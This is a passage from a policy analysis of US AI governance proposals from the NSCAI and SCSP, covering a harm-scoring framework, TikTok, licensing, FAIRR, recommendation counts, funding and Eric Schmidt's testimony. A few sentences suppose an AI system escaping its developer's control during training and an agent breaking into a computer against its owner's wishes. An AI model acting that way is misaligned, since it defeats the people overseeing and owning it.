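The first four scores for missed cancers add up to 16 out of 20, so severity is 0.80. The other four add up to 13 out of 20, so likelihood is 0.65. The magnitude of the harm is therefore 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52. For earlier detection, the impact is 18/20 = 0.90 and the likelihood is 7/10 = 0.70, which gives 0.63.

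The regulator then compares these numbers with thresholds it chooses. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set the threshold at 0.5, this use would be highly consequential on both counts, which means only that the agency should pay attention to it. The agency could subsidize the system, require safeguards or ban it. The framework offers no rule for choosing among these options, although it suggests that a use whose benefits outweigh its harms might go ahead.

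The scores help show which safeguards matter. If a doctor checked the cleared scans, missed cancers would be easier to catch, and the score for difficulty of detection might fall from 4 to 2. The harm score would then fall to 0.44, below the threshold. But if that took the system off the agency's list, a busy hospital might stop having doctors check the scans without anyone noticing. To address this, the project proposed reassessing systems periodically, but it left open whether the regulator or the company should do it.

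The arithmetic has bigger problems when regulators combine harms. The authors suggested averaging the harms within each category, and they listed five examples of physical injury, including misdiagnosis. If the FDA scored all five and gave the other four the lowest marks (a magnitude of 0.04 each), the category's average would be:

(0.52 + 4 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.14

The hospital system now looks harmless, although it misses as many cancers as before. A regulator can avoid this by scoring only the relevant harms or by giving them more weight. The project allowed both, and said that a single harm could be enough to make a use highly consequential. It also warned, sensibly, that a score of 4 isn't exactly twice as much as a 2, but this undermines a method that adds and multiplies the scores.

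The "disproportionality" factor produces the strangest result. A disaster that killed everyone would get a 5 for scale, scope and duration, but only a 1 for disproportionality, because it would affect everyone equally. Its total of 16 out of 20 would equal the severity score for the missed cancers. A sensible regulator would reject this score, and the authors expected regulators to use their judgment. But the result suggests that they designed the scores with discrimination in mind rather than catastrophe. None of their ten categories is about losing control of an AI system, so a regulator would have to enter that risk as a malfunction that might cause injury or death.

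The framework suits the problems that sector regulators already handle, such as biased hiring software. Under the framework, agencies would write down their reasons and publish their assessments in a registry, with exceptions for national security and trade secrets. Stephanie Tolbert, who led the Johns Hopkins work, said in the Special Competitive Studies Project's announcement that she hoped the registry would show companies and the public how regulators judge each case.

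No federal regulator appears to have adopted the framework or set up such a registry. The White House budget office's rules for "high-impact" AI apply a similar idea, but they cover the government's own systems, not what companies sell.

### TikTok

The third action concerned apps from "countries of concern", especially TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The project feared that the Chinese government could influence what American voters saw, and that generative AI would make this easier. ByteDance was already testing a chatbot called Tako on TikTok in Southeast Asia. The company would learn more about users from what they told such a chatbot.

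SCSP proposed that Congress first restrict TikTok through a bill that fall, with enforcement from the start of 2024. It also proposed that the government develop a broader policy for judging other foreign platforms by their risks. Bills for both already existed.

This was the most successful of the five proposals, though it came too late for the election. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The law also let the president act against other apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which covered some of the second step. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement until January 2026, when a new company with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American app. ByteDance kept just under 20%.

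This safety measure addresses misuse by a rival state, the kind of danger that is easiest to address while competing against China, and it required only a Chinese company to give anything up.

### A central authority, eventually

Fourth, the project proposed that Congress consider a central AI authority "over time". The authority would deal with issues that cut across sectors and fill gaps between the regulators. The staff had argued against a central regulator in 2022, and in 2023 they still treated it as a supplement to the sector agencies.

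The project also wanted Congress to make companies disclose information about their commercial generative models and the data used to train them. This requirement would have applied to developers whatever their customers did with the models, so the project accepted some regulation of models themselves, even though its plan was based on uses.

In a long footnote, the staff identified a threat to the whole approach, which required agencies to apply old laws to a new technology. American courts had traditionally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a principle known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court was about to reconsider that principle, and abolished it in June 2024. Agencies can still regulate AI under their existing powers, but a company that thinks an agency has read an old law too broadly now has a better chance in court. New legislation is therefore more important,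 but the project had put the main new institution near the bottom of its list.

Congress has not created the authority. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers and has no power to regulate them.

### The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience

The final proposal was an international body called the Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR). The project wanted the United States and Britain to make its creation a central result of the AI safety summit that Britain was to host in November 2023. FAIRR would belong to the G20, the group of large economies that includes China, and would work on three subjects:

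- criminals and terrorists using generative AI
- serious harm to society, such as discrimination by biased systems
- governments using AI against other countries, for example in influence operations or digital spying

FAIRR would have no treaty and could not issue binding rules. The staff thought that a treaty would have little chance in the US Senate and that countries trusted one another too little anyway. Members would instead agree on common standards, which each country's regulators would apply at home. Other members would review how well they did so.

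The project modeled its proposal on international finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, also relies on peer review and puts countries with weak controls on a public "gray list". Investors and banks then become more cautious about those countries, which gives their governments a reason to improve. The project expected companies to withdraw from countries that broke FAIRR's rules, or to invest less there. This seems optimistic. Banks have to worry about handling dirty money from a gray-listed country, but it isn't clear why a company would stop using a good Chinese or American AI model because the model's home country had failed a review.

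The project had two reasons for including China. The first was that rules covering most of the world economy would be harder to ignore. The second was about competition. Even if the members failed to agree on anything, China would be less likely to set up a rival body with rules that Washington disliked.

Countries outside the G20 could join if they were home to a company whose model had taken more than a certain amount of computing to train. The staff didn't set the threshold. Their example of a model that might qualify was Falcon 40B, from the United Arab Emirates, which has 40 billion parameters, or weights. Its developers trained it on about a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

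6 × 40 billion × 1 trillion = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

President Biden's October 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about 400 times as high as FAIRR's. FAIRR's lower threshold would have let in far more companies, and by now a great many could meet it.

Those companies would have full votes, unlike in the International Telecommunication Union, which the project cited as a precedent. Companies take part in the union's work, but only governments have formal votes. To keep governments in control, the project proposed giving countries twice as many votes in total as companies. Each country would have at least one vote, and the countries' votes would be divided according to how many qualifying companies each had.

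Suppose there are 300 votes, 200 for countries and 100 for companies. Ten companies qualify, six of them American, three Chinese and one Emirati. The member countries are the United Arab Emirates and the 20 members the G20 had in the summer of 2023, counting the European Union as a country. The 18 without a qualifying company get one vote each, and the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates share the remaining 182 country votes.

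| | Government's votes | Companies' votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 109 | 60 | 56% |
| China | 55 | 30 | 28% |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 10 | 9% |
| The other 18 together | 18 | 0 | 6% |

If American companies voted with their government, the United States would win every simple-majority vote. China, India and Brazil would have little reason to join. The formula also gives more influence to countries with more companies that train large models, so a government could gain influence over AI safety by paying for more large training runs.

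The staff proposed that governments provide most of the forum's budget, because they thought a forum funded mainly by companies would lose its legitimacy.

FAIRR's three subjects don't include loss of control, which is surprising for a forum with China because an AI system that escaped its makers' control would threaten both countries and benefit neither. In the report's foreign policy memo, the project assigned the study of that risk to a separate group of experts.

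Nobody created FAIRR. Britain did invite China to its summit, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, but the summit led to more summits and a scientific report rather than a permanent forum. In July 2025 China proposed its own global AI organization, which is roughly what the project had hoped to prevent. Before that year's G20 summit, which the United States boycotted, Alden and Chan's *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance* described AI governance as split between competing blocs. The United Nations has since started a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) still found international coordination "limited and uneven".

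### The case for licensing models

Others in 2023 wanted the government to control the most capable models before anyone used them. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said something similar. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

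Under the project's plan, bank regulators can step in when a bank uses a model to judge loan applications, and the FDA may have a role when a hospital uses the same model for diagnosis. No sector regulator is responsible for the model before either of them adopts it. The project accepted this because it thought the same model could be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and that people who knew the field could best tell which. It also said that regulation "rightly moves slowly", since good rules require a clear understanding of the harm.

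Licensing had its own problems. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford paper, warns that it is difficult to set standards for a model without knowing its application, and that licenses may protect established companies. Brookings also considered licensing anti-competitive. Suspicion is reasonable when a market leader asks for a law that would make it harder for competitors to enter.

CNAS (2023) argued that the most advanced models needed dedicated safeguards in addition to sector rules, because they develop new abilities unpredictably and are hard to make reliably safe. This is the best reply to the project, since some of the worst dangers don't belong to any sector. FDA approval rules wouldn't stop a terrorist from using a model to design a pathogen. A model could also escape its developer's control during training, before it has any customers. And if a model has a fault that affects banks, hospitals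 and airlines, three regulators may each find part of the problem, but none of them can make the developer fix it.

The project could answer that its central authority would fill such gaps, but it had set no date for the authority, even though it predicted "extremely powerful" capabilities within five years. Slow regulation is sensible if harm arrives gradually and people can correct it, but it is poorly suited to a danger that might do its damage the first time it occurs.

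Governments that first focused on how AI is used have tended to move toward the CNAS position. The UK government, which also relied on existing regulators, later argued for binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose models. The European Union began with a law about uses and added duties for developers of such models, which took effect in August 2025. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggested regulating the large companies that build the models instead of particular models or uses. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does this in part, because its strictest duties fall on the largest developers. Laws like California's may not last, because President Trump issued an executive order to try to stop states from regulating AI (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #67*).

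Congress never passed a licensing law, but in June 2026 the executive branch used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* had identified export controls as one of the more promising existing powers for controlling releases, while noting that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. Anthropic decided that it could comply with the order only by blocking everyone, and Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, described the result as a de facto ban on the company's most powerful model. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic changed the model's safety protections.

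Trump signed an order on 2 June for a nominally voluntary system in which developers can ask whether an unreleased model has cyber capabilities that call for government oversight. Reddy writes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the system within weeks to shape the release terms of two leading models. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* concluded that America had started licensing AI releases and seemed to be making up the rules as it went along.

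The project was right that the government could act against an AI danger under existing powers. But those powers belonged to national security and trade officials, not to the sector regulators the project had relied on. When these officials decided that a general-purpose model was too dangerous to release freely, they had neither a published standard nor a specialized agency to apply one, because Congress, as the project had advised, had put off creating a central AI authority.

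## Counting the recommendations and the money

About two-thirds of the headline recommendations in both the 2021 and 2023 reports aim to make the United States more competitive or to get more AI into use. Roughly a quarter address some kind of safety, mostly protection against misuse, and none deals mainly with loss of control. The money is split much more unevenly, although the dollar figures are easier to misread.

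### How the count works

The executive summary of NSCAI's 2021 report covers all 16 chapters in similar detail, which makes it the fairest text to count from. The count includes every separate action that the commissioners asked the government to take. It excludes a general aim, such as adopting AI in all areas of intelligence, if the sentences after it break the aim into actions. If the commissioners asked for two things in one sentence, such as a new foundation and more research institutes, those count as two. This method gives 60 recommendations. Lawyers who counted in the full report found more than 100.

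Next, give each recommendation one code, based on the reason the commissioners gave for it rather than its likely effect:

- Competitiveness or adoption: strengthening American technology, industry or military power, or spreading the use of AI
- Reliability: making AI systems work as intended
- Misuse and rights: preventing harmful uses of AI, including by the American government
- Loss of control: keeping advanced systems from pursuing goals of their own
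- Mixed: a competitive reason and a safety reason together

| Chapters of the 2021 report (recommendations in each) | Code |
|---|---|
| 2 (4), 3 (6), 5 (4), 6 (3), 9 (1), 10 (2), 11 (6), 12 (1), 13 (2), 14 (7), 16 (3) | All competitiveness or adoption |
| 15 (3) | Two competitiveness or adoption, one mixed |
| 7 (4) | All reliability |
| 1 (5), 8 (6) | All misuse and rights |
| 4 (3) | Two misuse and rights, one mixed |

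Counting the recommendations in the 2023 report's six memos takes more judgment because their layouts differ. The governance memo has five actions, and the defense memo has four priorities plus three further proposals. SCSP's executive summary lists three main points each for innovation, the economy and foreign policy. The intelligence memo brings the total to 26 with five more: everyday use of generative AI within two years, a shared model, an official in charge of AI budgets, standards for the quality of analysis, and a directive on acceptable uses.

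The 2023 report makes six recommendations on misuse and rights. Four come from the governance memo, and the other two are the Pentagon's defenses against AI attacks and the intelligence directive. The standards for analysis are the only recommendation on reliability. Two recommendations are mixed. The tool for finding highly consequential uses looks for benefits as well as harms, and the State Department's effort aims to reduce AI's worst risks while supporting its best uses.

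| | 2021 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness or adoption | 41 (68%) | 17 (65%) |
| Reliability | 4 (7%) | 1 (4%) |
| Misuse and rights | 13 (22%) | 6 (23%) |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 2 (3%) | 2 (8%) |
| Total | 60 | 26 |

The two columns are almost the same. Each recommendation accounts for nearly four percentage points in the 2023 column, so the small differences between the columns mean very little.

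Two of the nine subjects that Congress assigned to the commission, or 22%, were plainly about harm. This is only a rough benchmark because the subjects were far from equal in size, but the commissioners gave safety about the same share. The project's staff arrived at a similar balance without instructions from Congress, which is better evidence of what the network's leaders wanted.

### Hard cases

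The pledge that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons doesn't fit any of the codes well. It bears on reliability, since an unreliable machine could start a nuclear war by mistake, but the commissioners wanted to keep machines out of the decision rather than make them better at it. The pledge goes under misuse and rights because it limits what governments may do with AI. Someone who defines loss of control as any machine acting without a human decision would put the pledge there instead, which would raise that count in the table from zero to one.

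Recommendations have to be coded by their stated reason, as the export controls show. In its longer list of recommendations on protecting technology, NSCAI wanted controls on chipmaking machines to deny rivals strategic or military advantages. Those controls count as competitiveness, even if they also keep AI away from a repressive police force. NSCAI also wanted controls on advanced AI chips to prevent human rights violations, so these count as misuse and rights, even if they also slow China's AI industry. A coder who went by effects would probably give both the same code.

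Relying on stated reasons is also a problem, because people in Washington can attach a competitive reason to nearly anything. When SCSP proposed that the government bring people together to set responsible rules for AI, it gave the purpose as "To ensure continued U.S. leadership". If that purpose makes all the governance recommendations count as mixed, only three of the 26 recommendations in the 2023 report (12%) still count as safety recommendations.

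### If reliability is a means to adoption

The commissioners argued that leaders and operators wouldn't adopt AI systems that kept failing. By that reasoning, their testing proposals count as adoption recommendations. The table shows how much counting them this way changes the share of recommendations aimed at safety, excluding mixed ones.

| | Reliability counted as safety | Reliability counted as adoption |
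|---|---|---|
| 2021 report, executive summary | 17 of 60 (28%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| 2021 report, with longer lists for five chapters | 26 of 74 (35%) | 17 of 74 (23%) |
| 2023 report | 7 of 26 (27%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |

The result changes by about seven points for the 2021 report and four for the 2023 report, but competitiveness is far ahead in both reports either way.

The middle row is a check on whether using the executive summary skews the count, since the commissioners may have cut more from some subjects than from others. For chapters 3, 4, 7, 9 and 14, the row uses the recommendations in the commission's separate chapter summaries. NSCAI made ten recommendations in chapter 7, for example, but put only four in the executive summary. It also left out two of chapter 4's five recommendations, those on verifying arms control agreements and stopping the spread of autonomous weapons.

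With the longer lists, the share for safety is higher, and the choice about reliability makes a bigger difference, 12 points. But 35% is probably too high, because two of the five expanded chapters are mainly about safety, while the chapters on talent, innovation and chips are still in their short form.

Chapter 1 could cause a bigger disagreement. Its five recommendations are about disinformation, cyberattacks, stolen data and biological threats, so they count as protection against misuse. But they mostly defend the United States against rivals such as China and Russia, and a second coder might reasonably count them as competition. Safety would then fall to 12 of 60 recommendations, or 20%, and to 13% if reliability were also counted as adoption.

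The codes here are one coder's judgments. The usual check is for a second person to code the same list without seeing the first set, and then to correct their agreement for luck. Two coders who assigned codes at random, but in the proportions of the 2021 column, would agree about 52% of the time, mainly because so many recommendations have the same code. Suppose two real coders agreed on 50 of the 60, or 83%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement, would be:

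(0.833 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.65

Researchers usually consider that decent but not excellent.

### What a count leaves out

This count gives keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons the same weight as drawing up a list of important technologies. It also doesn't measure feasibility. The White House could issue the nuclear pledge in an afternoon, but bringing advanced chipmaking back to America takes years and tens of billions of dollars.

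A count of the recommendations also ignores their order. Forty adoption measures and four testing measures might be a good mix if the testing came first, but a dangerous one if it came last. NSCAI called its recommendations "interlocking and mutually reinforcing" and wanted the government to carry them out together. But it set deadlines in 2021 and 2025 for the military to adopt AI, and none for the testing recommendations in chapter 7.

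Published studies of similar documents have mostly addressed different questions. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena coded 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines for a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They found transparency in 73 of them and avoiding harm, which included safety and security, in 60. Both the commission's report and the project's would easily pass this test because one passage on a principle is enough, so the method doesn't distinguish a document with a chapter on safety from one with a paragraph.

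Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022) instead closely read AI strategies from the United States, China, France and Germany. They found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive but wanted different futures from it. So some of the urgency in the 2021 report may be normal for this kind of document.

### The $32 billion and the $40 billion

The 2021 report has an appendix of spending requests, NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, with 63 lines. The largest is for AI research outside the Defense Department, in billions of dollars for fiscal years 2022 to 2026:

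2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62

The famous $32 billion covers only the last year of a five-year request for $62 billion. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the detailed plan for chapter 11, describes spending as doubling every year from $1 billion in 2020, which would bring it to $32 billion in 2025. The funding table reaches that figure a year later, presumably because the 2021 budget was already settled when the commissioners wrote the table.

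Some news coverage gave a different headline figure. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the commission wanted $40 billion now as a "modest down payment", with hundreds of billions to follow. Research Professional News' *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn* used the same phrase for the $32 billion.

The $40 billion most likely includes military research. According to the American Institute of Physics, the commissioners also wanted the Defense Department to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. Adding that to the $32 billion for civilian research gives $40 billion. If so, $40 billion is what the government would spend in 2026 alone, not a sum to spend at once or the cost of the whole plan. Read literally, the funding table lists the $8 billion for every year from 2022, which would bring the five-year total for civilian and military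 research to $102 billion.

The two parts of the $40 billion come from chapters 2 and 11. Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained from those chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Abstaining was to their credit, and it suggests they thought the research money might benefit their employers.

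Adding up the rest of the table is risky. The proposed National Technology Foundation would get $51 billion over the same five years, but some of that is also counted in the $62 billion, because the foundation would be one of the agencies funding AI research. Another line describes a "10-year, $1 billion" program for the intelligence agencies but gives the amount as $1 billion annually from 2022 to 2032. The program would cost $1 billion in total under the first reading and $11 billion under the second. The commissioners warned that all the figures were initial estimates.

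### Money for testing and security

Three of the 63 lines pay for testing or reliability. Another five, all from chapter 1, pay for security against misuse.

| Purpose | Yearly request |
|---|---|
| AI test beds at NIST | $25 million |
| Responsible-AI officials and their staff | $21.5 million |
| Independent testing of security systems that could affect Americans | $1.2 million |
| Research on detecting and tracing fake media | $60 million to $80 million |
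| Task force on foreign influence | $30 million |
| Research on cyber defense using AI | $20 million |
| Study on speeding up AI cyber defense | $10 million |
| Review of the SolarWinds hack | $6.5 million |

The testing and reliability lines add up to $47.7 million, or $1 for every $42 of civilian AI research in 2022 and $1 for every $670 in 2026. The security lines add up to between $126.5 million and $146.5 million. A few small lines for the State Department, such as $2 million for research grants on malign influence, arguably belong with them.

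Independent testing got little more than a $1 million line for tracking foreign public opinion. Neither the Pentagon's "entirely new type" of testing nor anything in chapter 4 got its own line, even though one of the chapter's recommendations begins with the word "Fund" and covers research on keeping autonomous weapons out of the wrong hands.

These comparisons make the commissioners look more careless about safety than they probably were, because staff cost much less than research programs. The Technology Competitiveness Council, the centerpiece of their plan for beating China, would have cost $2 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the sum for responsible-AI officials, but it doesn't mean the commissioners cared ten times as much about responsible AI as about competing with China.

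Some of the $62 billion would have gone to reliability. The plan for chapter 11 lists 11 priority research areas, including testing, robust machine learning and risk assessment. NSCAI didn't set an amount for each. If agencies had split the money evenly among the 11, those three would have received almost $17 billion over five years. So reliability's share of civilian research could have ranged from well under 1% to more than a quarter, depending on what agencies chose to fund.

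The 11 areas include "Toward more general AI" but not alignment. The entry on testing comes closest to covering loss of control. In it, the commissioners wanted better ways to "explore, predict, and control" how a system behaves, so that combined systems wouldn't have unexpected harmful effects.

### What Congress provided

Congress doesn't vote on a single sum for AI research, so the best comparison is with what agencies spent. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts civilian AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The commissioners had asked for $16 billion for that year, so they got about a fifth of it. Spending still more than tripled from $1 billion in 2020, growing about 27% a year. At that rate it would reach $32 billion in the mid-2030s.

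Three years after the commission set the $32 billion target, SCSP (2024) was still asking for the money and complained that the gap between strategy and funding threatened America's lead in technology. Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS, and the country kept its lead without the federal money. That weakens the argument that the country needed the $32 billion to compete, at least over five years.

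Congress was much more generous with chips. The commission requested $15 billion in grants for chip manufacturing in its funding table, and the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion in incentives. Funding for testing stayed small. In March 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on its new AI Safety Institute.

The shortfall in research money probably hurt safety as well as competitiveness. CSIS argues that companies spend too little on work that helps everyone but brings them little short-term profit, such as interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy. Those are close to the subjects on the commissioners' list of 11, and private investors have less reason to fund them than the next model.

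## What Schmidt and Bajraktari told Congress and the public

In 2023 Eric Schmidt warned several times that AI might one day kill large numbers of people, in blunter terms than the commission or the project used in print. But he rarely asked for binding limits on the companies that build AI, and he opposed the best-known proposal to slow them down. Yll Bajraktari's statements were much closer to the project's reports.

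A statement submitted to Congress usually deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, because its author had time to revise it. Schmidt's first testimony of 2023 is an exception, because he left his main concern out of the written version.

### The House hearing

Schmidt testified to a House technology subcommittee on 8 March 2023 as the project's chairman. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023), he mentioned bias, inequality and new security problems. He wanted online platforms to know where their content came from and who their users were, to publish the algorithms they use to promote content, and to be accountable for those algorithms. These would be real obligations, but for platforms such as social media sites rather than for the developers of AI models.

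About half of Schmidt's written testimony is an opening statement that he had ChatGPT write in his voice. He clearly labeled it as such and called it mostly accurate. The statement contains the testimony's plainest call for rules, that generative AI should face "appropriate regulation and oversight". Schmidt may have agreed, but the line is weak evidence of his view because ChatGPT wrote it.

The written testimony never mentions China, but at the hearing Schmidt called China "my primary focus" and described the competition as a "national emergency", according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023).

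The subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, asked Schmidt how to make AI safe without stifling innovation. He complained that people always imagine the Terminator films, and said the industry was "precisely not working on those things". "Not yet," said Mace. Schmidt replied that the industry wasn't likely to. He wanted the government to fund basic research and American companies to build the products, after which Congress could "work on the edges where you have misuse".

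Schmidt made a better argument later in the hearing, when he pointed out that Congress can regulate AI built in the United States but not in China. That is a good reason to want American companies to lead, but their lead makes people safer only if Congress is willing to regulate them, and Schmidt had just advised its members to regulate only at the edges.

Schmidt described some serious dangers. He said AI could help people design viruses. Training a powerful model is expensive, but anyone who gets hold of the finished model can run it on a laptop, so he expected terrorists to use the technology. He also imagined a war in which North Korea attacks the United States and China stops it, all within a millisecond. No human could decide that quickly, and he admitted he had no good solution.

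He also worried that a military system might be trained to pursue one outcome while its operator had different incentives and society wanted something else. This concern is closer to the problem of misalignment than the definition the project published six months later, which was mostly about faulty content.

Schmidt also told the subcommittee that the government had adopted about half of the commission's recommendations. He later estimated that two-thirds of its draft legislation had been adopted. He did not provide a list for either estimate.

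### The pause and the open letters

Two weeks after the hearing, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit whether the laboratories followed them.

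Schmidt opposed a six-month AI pause because it "will simply benefit China". Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, reported that Schmidt preferred to bring everybody together quickly to discuss guardrails and to let the industry "try to get its act together". He expected a government response to be clumsy because so few officials understood the technology.

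His point about China was a fairly reasonable objection to a pause by American companies alone. The project thought that year that the leading Chinese developers were at least a few months behind, so a six-month pause could have used up much of the American lead. It is a weaker objection to the pause the signers proposed, which would have included Chinese laboratories, but the letter did not explain how anyone would get those laboratories to join or check that they had stopped.

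In the same interview, Schmidt said that people might be understating the dangers, since large models were showing behavior that nobody understood. He feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies rushed to release products without knowing what they were doing. Such a race is normally an argument for rules that bind everyone, because a company that takes its time loses customers to one that doesn't. Voluntary guidelines work only if every company trusts the others to follow them, and Schmidt didn't explain why companies would have that trust.

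Schmidt publicly opposed the letter, so he is unlikely to have signed it, and there is no sign that Bajraktari did. Neither man is among the hundreds of signatories listed under the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence statement on extinction published in May 2023. Eric Horvitz, the commissioner who became an adviser to the project, is on the list.

We can't infer much about Schmidt's beliefs from the missing names. The statement contains no specific policy proposal, so even the heads of the companies competing to build the technology could sign it, and Schmidt was saying similar things that month.

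### Warnings without limits

At a Wall Street Journal conference in London in May 2023, Schmidt called his concern about AI "actually existential". Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023) quotes him defining the term as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". He thought AI would "reasonably soon" be able to find unknown flaws in software or discover new kinds of biology. According to Information Age's *AI could lead to many many deaths*, he compared AI to nuclear technology and worried that "evil people" would misuse it.

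These warnings are about misuse. "Existential risk" usually means a danger to humanity's survival or its whole future, but a large conventional war would count as one by Schmidt's definition.

He was more precise at his event with Representative Mike Gallagher. According to FDD's transcript, he defined an extreme risk as the ability to harm more than 10,000 people, a number he admitted was arbitrary, and an existential risk as the death of everyone on the planet. He said he had decided to work on both. AI didn't yet pose either danger, he said, but future versions might.

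In London, Schmidt called regulation a "broader question for society" and doubted that the government would create a new regulator, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Former Google CEO Calls AI An 'Existential Risk'*. At the FDD event, he advised Congress to wait until it had a clearer target. He hoped that the European Union would not put its draft AI law into effect, and warned that a law on AI in critical infrastructure would probably ban its use there, because the models can't explain themselves.

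Schmidt asked for an AI "czar" to coordinate the government's own work, like the council under the vice president that the commission had proposed. The Record covered the proposal under the headline *US needs an AI czar to help regulate risky technology*. Such an official might eventually propose limits on companies but wouldn't have the power to impose them.

His most urgent request was for companies to keep their models secret. Meta had released its LLaMA model to researchers that year, and by his account it leaked within 48 hours. Better security would keep dangerous models away from criminals and valuable ones away from Chinese competitors, so it is unclear from this request which mattered more to him.

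A reporter asked Schmidt about creating an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can enter nuclear sites. Schmidt called that agency "very, very invasive" and thought letting inspectors read companies' code would be a big jump. He added that this "may be necessary", the closest he came on record that spring to supporting a binding limit.

He also suggested that China's list of extreme and existential risks might be the same as America's, and that someone with the authority should ask China. Gallagher answered that Americans would fear AI that controlled every citizen's decisions, while Xi Jinping would regard it as a goal. Gallagher was probably right about surveillance, but two governments that disagree about it can still both want to avoid an engineered plague or an AI system that neither can stop. American and Chinese officials met to discuss the risks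 of AI the following May.

### Two statements to the Senate

The U.S. Senate held nine forums on AI in the fall of 2023. Schmidt wrote for the last one, which was on national security and came right after a session on safeguarding against AI risks. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023), who hosted the forum, told the participants on 6 December that he would begin with innovation and competition with the Chinese government.

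Bajraktari's statement almost certainly comes from a different forum. He referred to the project's September summit as "last month", so the statement dates from October, when the senators met to discuss innovation.

| | Schmidt | Bajraktari |
|---|---|---|
| Order of topics | Growth of AI, research money, the spread of powerful models, jobs, war, military adoption, intelligence | Why AI matters, China, funding, research tools, people, organization, governance |
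| Dangers | Misuse of cheap models, job losses, an arms race, disinformation, cyberattacks, loss of America's military advantage | Loss of America's lead, disruption of work, unspecified harms |
| Requests | $32 billion for research, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, human control in robotic war, goals for military readiness with leaders who enforce them | $32 billion for research, shared computing, more visas for skilled workers, a commission on automation, guidelines for schools, a technology council and an office to study global competition, regulation by sector |
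| Place of China | First named on the last of five pages | Named before any of the requests, as a reason for them |

In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, Schmidt gave more attention to the spread of powerful models than the project had. Companies test a model and add safeguards after training it, and he thought a sophisticated attacker could easily remove the safeguards. Cheaper models, many of them open, were 18 months to two years behind the best ones. (He mentioned in passing that he had invested in some of the companies that make them.) Any dangerous capability of a leading laboratory's model would therefore be available around the world within a few years.

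His answer was to agree on thresholds in advance: "if the model can do X, then we should stop and consider". This is a better idea than a fixed pause because it depends on what a model can do rather than on the date. He also expected the power of models to grow between 1,000 and 10,000 times over the next decade, which works out as:

1,000^(1/10) ≈ 2.0 and 10,000^(1/10) ≈ 2.5

At that rate, models would become 2 to 2.5 times as powerful every year. A threshold based on model size would soon cover ordinary products, while one based on a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, would go out of date more slowly.

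However, Schmidt didn't say what X might be or who would do the testing. He thought some of the tests were too dangerous to publish, so somebody would have to run them in private. He also didn't ask for a law requiring companies to stop, and without one his proposal was only advice to them. Anthropic had already published its own policy of this kind that September.

He was also confident that the government could regulate AI agents, which act on a person's behalf. The same laws would apply to agents as to people, and owners would be responsible for what their agents did. That would deter owners from using agents to commit fraud. It would do less to stop an agent from breaking into a computer against its owner's wishes, because the owner may not know until the damage is done.

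Schmidt thought governments were unlikely to agree on restrictions for robotic weapons, but could probably agree on meaningful human control. He said the meeting between Biden and Xi that November had shown this. But the two presidents had agreed only to talks about AI. Their statement on human control came a year later and covered only nuclear weapons.

Most of his specific requests were about getting the military to use more AI. He warned that America could lose its military advantage "within the next decade" if it didn't move faster. The commission had made almost the same forecast two years earlier, in 2021, so his deadline was two years later than the commission's.

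Bajraktari put governance last of his five subjects and defended it on competitive grounds, writing that governments that balanced innovation with safety would "gain a competitive advantage". His statement doesn't mention AGI, terrorists or loss of control. This is not very surprising at a forum on innovation, but he could have raised them in his section on governance.

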